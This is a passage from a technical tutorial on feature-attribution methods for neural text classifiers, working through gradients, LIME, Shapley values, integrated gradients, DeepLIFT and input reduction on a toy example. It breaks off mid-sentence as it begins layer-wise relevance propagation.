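Suppose the word at position $t$ has a vector with $d$ components, $w_{t,1}$ to $w_{t,d}$. The gradient of the score $f$ with respect to this word is a list of $d$ slopes:

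$$\nabla_t f = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{t,1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{t,d}}\right)$$

Each slope is the change in the score per unit of change in one component, for a tiny change with everything else fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure also used to adjust the weights in training, computes the slopes for all the words in one backward pass through the network.

For the one-layer convolutional classifier, the result is short enough to write down. Max pooling sends the backward signal only to the n-gram that gave the filter its maximum, and the ReLU lets it through only if that maximum is positive. The gradient is therefore

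$$\nabla_t f = \sum_j W_j\, \mathbf{f}_j(t)$$

where $W_j$ is the output weight of filter $j$, and $\mathbf{f}_j(t)$ is the block of filter weights that multiplied the word's vector. The sum covers only the filters with a positive maximum from an n-gram containing the word.

In the toy classifier's sentence, "not good film", both maxima come from "not good", and the output weights are 1 for filter A and −2 for filter B. This gives

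- not: 1 × (0, 0) − 2 × (0, 2) = (0, −4)
- good: 1 × (1, 0) − 2 × (1, 0) = (−1, 0)
- film: (0, 0), because neither maximum comes from "good film"

The slope for "good" is negative because of the word before it. Making "good" slightly more approving would raise the score through A but lower it twice as fast through B.

### From a gradient to one number

A heatmap needs one number per word, and there are several ways to get it:

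| Word | Gradient | Norm | Squared norm | Signed sum | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (0, −4) | 4 | 16 | −4 | −4 |
| good | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| film | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The norm is the length of the gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared components. It is the fastest rate at which the score can change when the word's vector moves a tiny distance. Arras and colleagues used the squared norm for text. The norm and squared norm rank the words of a text in the same order, so a deletion test gives the same result for both, but squaring makes "not" look 16 times as important as "good" instead of four times. Neither can be negative, so a heatmap of norms doesn't distinguish words that support the class from words that oppose it.

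The signed sum describes how the score responds to adding the same small amount to every component of the word vector, which is an arbitrary change. Rotating all the word vectors and filter weights together would change the signed sums, but every text's score, the norms and gradient times input would stay the same.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope for each component of a word's vector by that component's value and adds up the products. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) derived it by treating each word as a switch that is 1 when the word is present. The slope of the output with respect to the switch is the dot product of the gradient and the word's vector. They then took the absolute value of this product.

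### Tiny changes and contributions

A gradient measures how a tiny change to a word's vector would affect the score, which is different from how much the word contributed to the score. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so any extra money should go into the second. But if the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

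The same happens with words if we replace "good", whose vector is (2, 0), with a weaker word such as "fine", whose vector is (1, 0). The score rises from −2 to −1, but every gradient in the sentence stays the same because the same filters respond to the same bigram. Sensitivity is therefore the same for both words, whereas gradient times input is −2 for "good" and −1 for "fine".

A word can matter even if its gradient is zero. If the first component of "film" rose from 0.5 to 3, "good film" would supply filter A's maximum and the score would rise to −1. The gradient is zero because a tiny change in that component would not change which phrase supplies the maximum.

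Gradient times input looks more like a contribution, but in the toy sentence its values add up to −6, while the score is −2. The missing +4 comes from filter B's bias of −2, which the output layer multiplies by −2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that this holds for ReLU networks in general:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f \cdot x + \nabla_b f \cdot b$$

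The first term is gradient times input, summed over all the features. The second is the corresponding sum for the biases $b$. Without biases, doubling the input of such a network doubles its score, and gradient times input adds up to exactly the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), says the sum equals the score only in linear models, which is too strict.

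The bias term can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that normalisation layers contain constants that act as biases and are often much larger than the explicit ones. They proposed adding each bias term to image heatmaps at the position where it arises. In the toy sentence, the +4 arises at the bigram "not good", and there is no obvious way to divide it between the two words.

### Saturation

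Gradients can also miss a feature that is responsible for the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

At $x = 0$ the output is $1 - 1 = 0$, and it rises with $x$ until $x = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the input has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient is zero because the function is flat there. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, because the product is still zero.

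This is known as saturation. It could easily occur in a sentiment classifier that counts praise only up to a limit. In a review full of praise, a slight change to any one word would make no difference, so every word would have a gradient near zero, even though the words together decided the result.

The formula with the bias term still adds up in this case, but it assigns the whole output of 1 to the constant 1 in the function and nothing to $x$. Srinivas and Fleuret accept this result because the formula needs no reference input, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what $x$ contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues instead average the gradients at points between a reference input and the real one, a method called integrated gradients. They call the property that gradients lack here "sensitivity", although most of the literature uses that word for the gradient itself.

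### From images to sentences

Simonyan and colleagues introduced the gradient heatmap for deep image classifiers in 2013 and called it a saliency map. They reasoned from a linear model, whose weights show how much each pixel matters. Close to a given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear function whose weights are the gradient. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute gradient among its three colour values. High values mark the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most".

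"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its saliency maps by using them to locate objects in photographs. A segmentation program outlined each object, using the pixels with saliency in the top 5% as samples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on labelled object locations. The maps clearly carry information about where objects are. But the segmentation program contributed to the result, and the test did not measure whether the maps identify what the classifier relied on.

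Denil and colleagues brought the method to text in 2014. Their network combined word vectors into sentence vectors, and those into a vector for a whole film review. They ranked the sentences of each review by gradient times input, kept only the top ones, and gave the shortened reviews to a separate, simpler classifier trained on full reviews. This classifier was 83.0% accurate on full reviews, 82.8% on the top fifth of the sentences and 73.2% on a random fifth. The ranking therefore selected sentences that reveal the reviewer's opinion. Since the accuracies come from a different classifier, they are only indirect evidence about what the first network used.

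Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, computed the absolute slope for every component of every word vector in three sentiment classifiers. All three were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update an internal vector at each step. One was a simple recurrent network, and the other two were LSTMs, which have gates that control what the network keeps. One of the LSTMs read the sentence in both directions. For "I hate the movie", all three classifiers had high values at "hate", and the two-way LSTM had almost none elsewhere.

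For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", only the words of the second clause had high gradients in the simple network. Yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive. The first clause must have decided the result despite its low gradients. Li and colleagues saw this as a limitation of first derivatives, which are only a rough guide to contributions in a strongly non-linear network.

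Li and colleagues studied negation and intensifiers by plotting the internal vectors for selected phrases and comparing them by eye, rather than by using gradients. Intensifiers such as "a lot" and "incredibly" strengthened a few components. Negation reversed some components, though less clearly. The vectors for "not good" and "not nice" lay among those of negative words, but "not bad" also lay closer to the negative words than to the positive ones, so the network had not simply learned to reverse whatever follows "not". Absolute gradients could not have shown a reversal, because they discard the sign.

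People can read too much into sensitivity heatmaps. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) presents a heatmap for a classifier that detects politeness in requests on Wikipedia, with much higher values at "help" than at "please". The paper suggests that asking for help reduces social distance. That may be true, but the heatmap shows only that the score is sensitive to changes at "help", not that the word made the request more polite.

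### Noisy gradients and their repair

Image heatmaps made from gradients usually look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider that the scatter may accurately reflect an odd way of classifying images, but they favour the explanation that gradients fluctuate sharply with very small changes to the image. When they changed an image too slightly for anyone to see, the classification stayed correct but the gradients for a single pixel changed considerably.

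The toy classifier shows how this can happen. If the first component of "film" rises from 1.99 to 2.01, "good film" replaces "not good" as the source of filter A's maximum. The score rises by 0.01, but the slope for "film" jumps from 0 to 1 and the slope for "good" drops from −1 to −2. A large network has many such switching points.

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the repairs into those that add noise and those that change the backward pass. SmoothGrad adds noise. It makes $n$ copies of the input $x$, adds different random noise $\epsilon_i$ to each, and averages the gradients:

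$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_i)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best heatmaps with noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the heatmaps by eye because they had no correct ones to compare them with. Their experiments therefore show that the heatmaps look better, but not that they are more accurate.

With many noisy copies, the average gradient is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network, as Sarpong and Commey note. This is not true of the many heatmaps that show averages of absolute values. Some of the noisy copies also fall outside the range of valid pixel values, and this adds further noise to almost every map, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024). The problem is worse for text, because a word vector with added noise usually corresponds to no word.

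Smoothing does little to fix saturation. In the one-ReLU example, the slope is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the average slope at $x = 2$ is the share of noisy copies that land below 1. This is about 2% if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues developed it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to show what activates a unit in an image network. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive, and deconvolution lets it through only if the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both, which removes everything that would lower the unit's activation. The pictures are much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues say that the result is not a true gradient.

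In the toy classifier, this rule blocks the signal to filter B because B's output weight is negative. This leaves (1, 0) for "good" and zero for "not", so the explanation of a negative score includes only the word "good". When we explain the score for a bad review, $-f$, the rule blocks filter A instead and gives (0, 4) for "not" and (2, 0) for "good". This reasonably explains why the review counts as bad, but in both cases the rule removes the opposing evidence. Guided backpropagation also gives zero in the one-ReLU example, and later tests found that its pictures hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones.

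### Why gradients remain in use

The main reason to use gradients is that they take little computation. Sarpong and Commey, whose literature search ended in April 2025, describe gradient methods as the family that needs the least, typically one or two backward passes. The number of passes does not grow with the length of the text, whereas removing words one at a time from a 400-word document takes 400 extra runs. SmoothGrad loses much of this advantage because 50 copies need 50 backward passes. A plain gradient also requires no reference input, and it is the same for any two networks that compute the same function.

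Sarpong and Commey list integrated gradients, which are built from plain gradients, among the preferred methods for text transformers, but they don't list plain gradients themselves. They call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because even gradients take a lot of computation in models with trillions of parameters.

Gradients are easier to justify as a quick first filter, as in ADAPT, which uses them to choose candidate tokens. The estimates may be poor, because swapping a token is not a tiny change, but ADAPT then measures the candidates' actual effects.

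## Absence: comparing an input with a blank or altered one

A gradient measures how a classifier's output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector, but people who ask for an explanation usually want to know what the classifier would have done without the word. A method for finding this out must define "without". It can set the word's vector to zero, replace the word with a special token, or delete the word and close the gap. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods by how they remove features, what model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

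The best-known methods differ mainly in the summary, which is easiest to see if the way of removing words stays the same. In the toy classifier, setting word vectors to zero gives eight versions of "not good film":

| Words present | A | B | Score A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| film | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, good | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| not, film | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
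| good, film | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| not, good, film | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Four effects account for all eight scores. The word "good" adds 2 and "film" adds 0.5. When "not" and "good" are both present, the score falls by 4. When "good" and "film" are both present, it falls by 0.5, because max pooling keeps only the higher of their two values. The methods differ in how they divide the two joint effects among the words.

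### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and records the change in the score:

$$\text{LOO}_t = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the text without the word at position $t$. From the table, the values are

- not: −2 − 2 = −4
- good: −2 − 0.5 = −2.5
- film: −2 − (−2) = 0

The leave-one-out values add up to −6.5, although the full text scores −2 and the blank text scores 0. Leave-one-out assigns each joint effect in full to both words, so it counts the −4 and the −0.5 twice. Each value still measures exactly how much the score changes when that word alone is removed.

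The method can miss words that have the same effect on the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network whose output grows with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero. Their gradients are also zero, because the output is saturated.

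Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used leave-one-out to find the causes of errors. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score marks a word whose removal would help the classifier. For a two-way LSTM trained on film reviews, the most negative score was −0.90, for "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The word "skip" also had a negative score in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". They also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction, a search that can find words that matter only in combination.

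### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make thousands of copies of a text with random words missing and run the classifier on each. They then fit a simple linear model $g$, which has one weight per word and predicts the classifier's output from the words present. The fit minimises

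$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between a copy $z$ and the original $x$, so copies that keep more of the text count for more. The term $\Omega$ limits the number of words with non-zero weights. These weights are the attribution. LIME treats a text as a collection of words, so all occurrences of "good" disappear together.

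The width $\sigma$ of the neighbourhood can change the answer considerably. Suppose the copies are the eight versions of the toy sentence, with no limit on the number of words. If $\sigma$ is very large, all eight count equally, and the best fit has weights of −2, −0.25 and 0.25 and a constant of 1.125. This model predicts −0.875 for the full sentence, whose actual score is −2. If $\sigma$ is very small, only the original and the copies that lack one word matter, and the weights become −4, −2.5 and 0, the same as in leave-one-out.

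LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. It does not guarantee that the weights and the constant add up to the score, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can measure how well the linear model fits the copies and report this with the explanation. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and it took about ten minutes for a large image network. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

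### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Applied to text, it starts from a blank input, adds the words one by one in some order and records how much each addition changes the score. A word's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all possible orders. For the toy sentence there are six:

| Order of adding | not | good | film |
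|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| not, film, good | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| good, not, film | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| film, not, good | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| film, good, not | −4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | −2 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The changes in every row add up to −2, so the averages do too. The effect of a pair of words goes to whichever comes later, so on average each word gets half of it. The average for "good" is therefore 2 − 2 − 0.25 = −0.25.

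Many orders share the same set $S$ of words already present, so the average is usually written as a sum over sets. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the words in $S$ present, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ words,

$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{t\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

There are $2^n$ sets, more than a million for a sentence of 20 words, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

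Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which connects these values to LIME. If the weight of each set in LIME's fit is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

and nothing limits the number of words, the fitted weights are exactly the Shapley values. The formula is infinite for the full text and the blank one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier on both. LIME's usual weighting does not have this effect. In the toy example, LIME with equal weighting found the Shapley values only because none of the effects involves all three words.

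Shapley values add up to the difference between the score for the full input and $v(\varnothing)$, the score with no words. They are also consistent, meaning that if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its attribution does not fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values have both properties and assign zero to missing features.

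The uniqueness holds only once $v$ is fixed, and $v$ can be chosen in several ways. Ideally, SHAP uses the average output over all inputs that share the words present. For text, this average covers everything a writer might have put in the gaps, so it is hard to estimate. Common shortcuts fill the gaps without regard to the surrounding words, or use one fixed reference. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging with and without regard to context gives the same result only if the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not.

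### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients add all the words at once, a little at a time. The method moves in a straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. If $w_{t,i}$ and $w'_{t,i}$ are component $i$ of the word at position $t$ in the real input and the reference, the word's attribution is

$$\text{IG}_t = \sum_{i} (w_{t,i} - w'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial w_{t,i}}\, d\alpha$$

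Take zero vectors as the reference for the toy sentence. At the point $\alpha$ on the path, the vectors are (0, $\alpha$) for "not", (2$\alpha$, 0) for "good" and (0.5$\alpha$, 0) for "film". The bigram "not good" gives filter A its maximum throughout, and filter B returns $2\alpha + 2\alpha - 2 = 4\alpha - 2$ for it, which the ReLU lets through only after $\alpha = 0.5$. The slopes are therefore

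- not, second component: 0 in the first half and −4 in the second half, an average of −2
- good, first component: 1 in the first half and −1 in the second half, an average of 0
- film: 0 throughout

Multiplying by the distances travelled, 1 for "not" and 2 for "good", gives −2, 0 and 0.

Now let "film" be the reference word in every position. The text "film film film" scores 0.5, so the attributions have to add up to −2.5. The first component of "good" moves from 0.5 to 2, and filter B returns $2\alpha + (0.5 + 1.5\alpha) - 2 = 3.5\alpha - 1.5$ for the first bigram. This becomes positive at $\alpha = 3/7$, earlier than before. For the remaining 4/7 of the path, the slope is −4 for "not" and −1 for "good":

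- not: 1 × (−4 × 4/7) ≈ −2.29
- good: 1.5 × (3/7 − 4/7) ≈ −0.21
- film: 0

The first component of "not" also changes, from 0.5 to 0, but its slope is zero. The attribution of "good" is now negative because it measures what "good" adds compared with the word "film", rather than what it adds to a blank text.

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method also solves the saturation problem in the one-ReLU example from Sundararajan and colleagues. The slope is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2, so the input gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output. Since the method uses only gradients, two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples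 to the original claims of uniqueness, and offer four new sets of axioms that single the method out.

A program approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough to get within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the attributions approximately add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, and using more steps if they do not.

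They also tried the method on a convolutional classifier with Kim's architecture, trained to predict whether a question's answer is a number, a date, a name, or yes or no. It gave high attributions to sensible phrases such as "how many" and "total number", but also to "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on both inputs and records the change in each unit. A ReLU whose input changes by $\Delta x$ and whose output changes by $\Delta y$ gets the multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta x$, which replaces the slope in backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's scores for the two inputs, as they do for integrated gradients.

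With zero vectors as the reference, filter B's value for "not good" rises from −2 to 2 before the ReLU and from 0 to 2 after it, so the multiplier is 2/4 = 0.5. Each of the two words contributed 2 to the rise before the ReLU, so each is credited with 1 of the filter's output, or −2 after multiplying by the output weight. Filter A adds 2 to the score for "good", so the final scores are −2 for "not", 0 for "good" and 0 for the third word.

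This matches integrated gradients because the average slope of a single ReLU along a straight path equals $\Delta y / \Delta x$. In deeper networks, the input to a later ReLU no longer changes in a straight line, so the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example in which DeepLIFT produces different attributions for two such networks that compute the same function. Max pooling is another weak point, since Shrikumar and colleagues had no better rule for it than using the gradient.

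A second rule, RevealCancel, treats the positive and negative changes at each ReLU separately and averages the effect of adding either one first. Take a network that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a reference of 0 for both. Integrated gradients and the Rescale rule attribute the whole output to the smaller input, while RevealCancel and Shapley values attribute 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

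### Why the answers differ

| Method | not | good | film | Sum | Cost for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −4 | −2.5 | 0 | −6.5 | $n$ extra runs |
| Shapley values | −2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −2 | up to $2^n$ runs |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 20 to 300 gradients |
| DeepLIFT, zero reference | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | two runs and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, "film" as reference | −2.29 | −0.21 | 0 | −2.5 | 20 to 300 gradients |

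All of these rows are correct. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the full sentence, so it assigns the full negative effect of the negation to both "not" and "good". The next three methods split that effect equally between the two words. They differ in how much credit they give "film", which would affect the output only if "good" were missing. Shapley values include versions of the sentence without "good", so "film" gets some credit. On the straight path, "good" and "film" increase together and "good" is always larger, so "film" never affects the output.

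Leave-one-out directly shows which single edit would change the result. Its values would be misleading as shares of the score, though, and a method whose values add up to the total is better for that purpose.

### What takes the word's place

The choice of replacement can matter as much as the choice of method. Deleting each word in the toy sentence and closing the gap changes the leave-one-out scores from −4, −2.5 and 0 to −2.5, −1.5 and 0. Deleting "not" leaves "good film", which scores only 0.5 because no bigram now has "good" as its second word. Deleting "good" leaves "not film", which scores −0.5.

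Sundararajan and colleagues recommend zero vectors for text. They admit that a text made of these is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents a word with no importance. Zero vectors also act like a mask token in some networks, though *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that this can fail in transformers that average over all tokens instead of reading the class from one marker token.

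In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five replacements for removed tokens on BERT and its relative RoBERTa. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. They removed the same tokens for each replacement, so they attribute differences in accuracy to how much the altered text differed from the model's training data. The best replacements were BERT's mask token and an attention mask, which stops the other words from attending to the removed ones. On film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa.

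The fifth replacement fills the gap with plausible words. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, ask BERT how likely each word $u$ is in the gap, and average the classifier's answers:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus t}) = \sum_u p(u \mid x_{\setminus t})\; p(y \mid x \text{ with } u \text{ at position } t)$$

In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a blank token lowers the probability of a positive review from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gives 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a low probability in that position, so it hardly affects an average weighted by those probabilities. Averaging over every possible replacement takes over 30,000 runs per token, so Kim and colleagues skip words with a probability below 0.00001.

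When they replaced the highest-scoring tokens of each review, the classifier's probability fell faster with this method's scores than with scores based on the blank token (area under the curve 0.497 against 0.528). However, the test used words sampled from BERT as replacements, which favours a method built on the same samples. The method can also give a low score to a word the classifier relies on, because BERT mostly puts the same word back if the context makes it almost certain.

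In Hase and colleagues' comparison, filling the gaps with BERT was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best replacement. This could happen even if the filled texts were natural. When most of a review is gone, BERT may write a plausible review with the opposite opinion, which would lower accuracy.

The reference also matters inside a network. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients within the layers of BERT and tested whether the attributions for the parts of a layer combined to match those for the whole layer. The reference for the attention part was the dominant factor in how well they matched, and the best choice was the vector of the token whose output they were explaining. The reference for the rest of the layer had little effect.

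### Texts unlike any in the training data

All these replacements except plausible words produce texts that no one would write. A common objection is that the score may then fall because the text is strange, not because the word is missing. Hase and colleagues don't accept this version of the argument. They reply that for one trained model the cause of the fall is clear, because replacing the word was the only change.

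Their own objection is that the explanation may not reflect what the model learned from data, which people expect of an attribution. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explains each prediction by replacing the word with the mask token. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. That output depends on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings, so the explanation does too.

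They propose to train the model on altered texts as well. Each example appears twice in its training batch, once complete and once with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but raised accuracy on altered texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements. This is strong evidence that unfamiliarity had caused much of the earlier loss. But this training produces a different model, so it can't help explain a decision that an existing classifier has already made.

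### Input reduction

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important words for as long as the prediction stays the same. They estimated importance with gradient times input, which chose the same words as leave-one-out.

The words that remain are not always the important ones one would expect. The experiments removed words only from the question in SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) and VQA (questions about an image), and only from the second sentence in SNLI (pairs of sentences where the second may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither). On average, 2.3 words remained for SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 for SNLI, with little or no loss of confidence. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence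 in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

People could not do the same. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly:

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Reduced, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1 score) | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
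| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

Workers choosing between a reduced text and a random selection of the same number of words preferred the reduced one 42 to 62% of the time, close to chance. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the reduced text is the model's only input.

They blame the models more than the explanations. A model trained only on complete inputs has never learned to give fragments low confidence. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", although the paragraph names two teams that practised in different places. A heatmap with a low score for "Broncos" would describe this model correctly. But the attributions are also unstable. In another question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to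 the least important.

To test their diagnosis, they fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, and the average length of the reduced SQuAD questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. The question about Tesla now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not help.

Another reply is that some of the leftover words may be real evidence for the model. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the second sentences in SNLI contain cues that let a classifier predict the label without seeing the first. When they gave reduced SNLI examples to a model of a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with a third of the time for a model that always gives the same class. Cues that both models learned from the training data would explain this, but so might a kind of overconfidence that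 both models share.

The search also contributes to the effect, because it selects fragments that preserve the prediction. Hase and colleagues found that even random search could find small sets of words that kept BERT's full confidence on SNLI. For models trained on altered texts, the best sets found by random search lost about 15 points of confidence. The difference was small on their other datasets, so unfamiliar inputs explain only part of the effect.

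### Removal in large language models

With large language models, the usual question is which parts of a prompt led to a given answer. Leave-one-out then compares the log-probability of the answer $Y$ with and without a passage $c_i$ of the context $C$:

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\})$$

A low score can mean that the model already knew the content from its training, which is how *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) interprets a below-average share of the positive scores. It can also mean that another passage contains the same information. Similarly, two words of praise in a review can both score low, because removing one leaves the other in place.

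Removing single tokens from a prompt often makes little sense. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains predictions from tables written out as text. Masking the "5" in "Age: 50" can leave an age of 0, so TabSHAP removes the whole entry instead. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) estimates Shapley values for models that take both images and text. It removes groups of tokens with an attention mask, one of the two replacements that did best for BERT.

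The larger obstacle is computation, since leave-one-out alone takes $n$ runs of the model for a prompt of $n$ tokens. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate all the leave-one-out values to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ with a number of evaluations of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, which does not grow with the length of the prompt. They also proved that no algorithm can do better in the same setting. The result depends on a stability assumption about the model. Their measurements were consistent with the assumption, but they tested the algorithm only on a small retrieval task.

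Other methods avoid running the model on altered prompts by explaining a substitute for it. *TokenShapley* (2025) stores an internal vector for the text before each token of the context, finds the stored vectors closest to the model's current one, and computes Shapley values for a predictor based on these neighbours. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to score how well the sentences of a prompt and a response fit together. A second network learns from the first to identify the influential sentences of a prompt and, once trained, needs no further queries to the language model.

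These explanations are right only if the substitute resembles the model. Incomplete prompts are also a problem here because, as Rezaee and colleagues note, masked prompts can differ from those the substitute learned from. To address this, they optionally send masked prompts to the language model from time to time during training and update the substitute with its answers.

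## Relevance: dividing the prediction score among the words

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the score from one ordinary run of the classifier and divides it among the input features, working backwards through the network one layer at a time. A feature's share of the score is its relevance, which is positive if the feature supports the class and negative if it opposes it. LRP doesn't need the many extra runs that leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values require, or the reference input that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT require. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers.

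### Passing the score backwards

The procedure starts at the output. The neuron for the class in question gets its own score as its relevance, and all the other output neurons get zero. Each neuron $j$ then sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow j}$, which is just a number, to every neuron $i$ that feeds into it from the layer below. The messages have to satisfy

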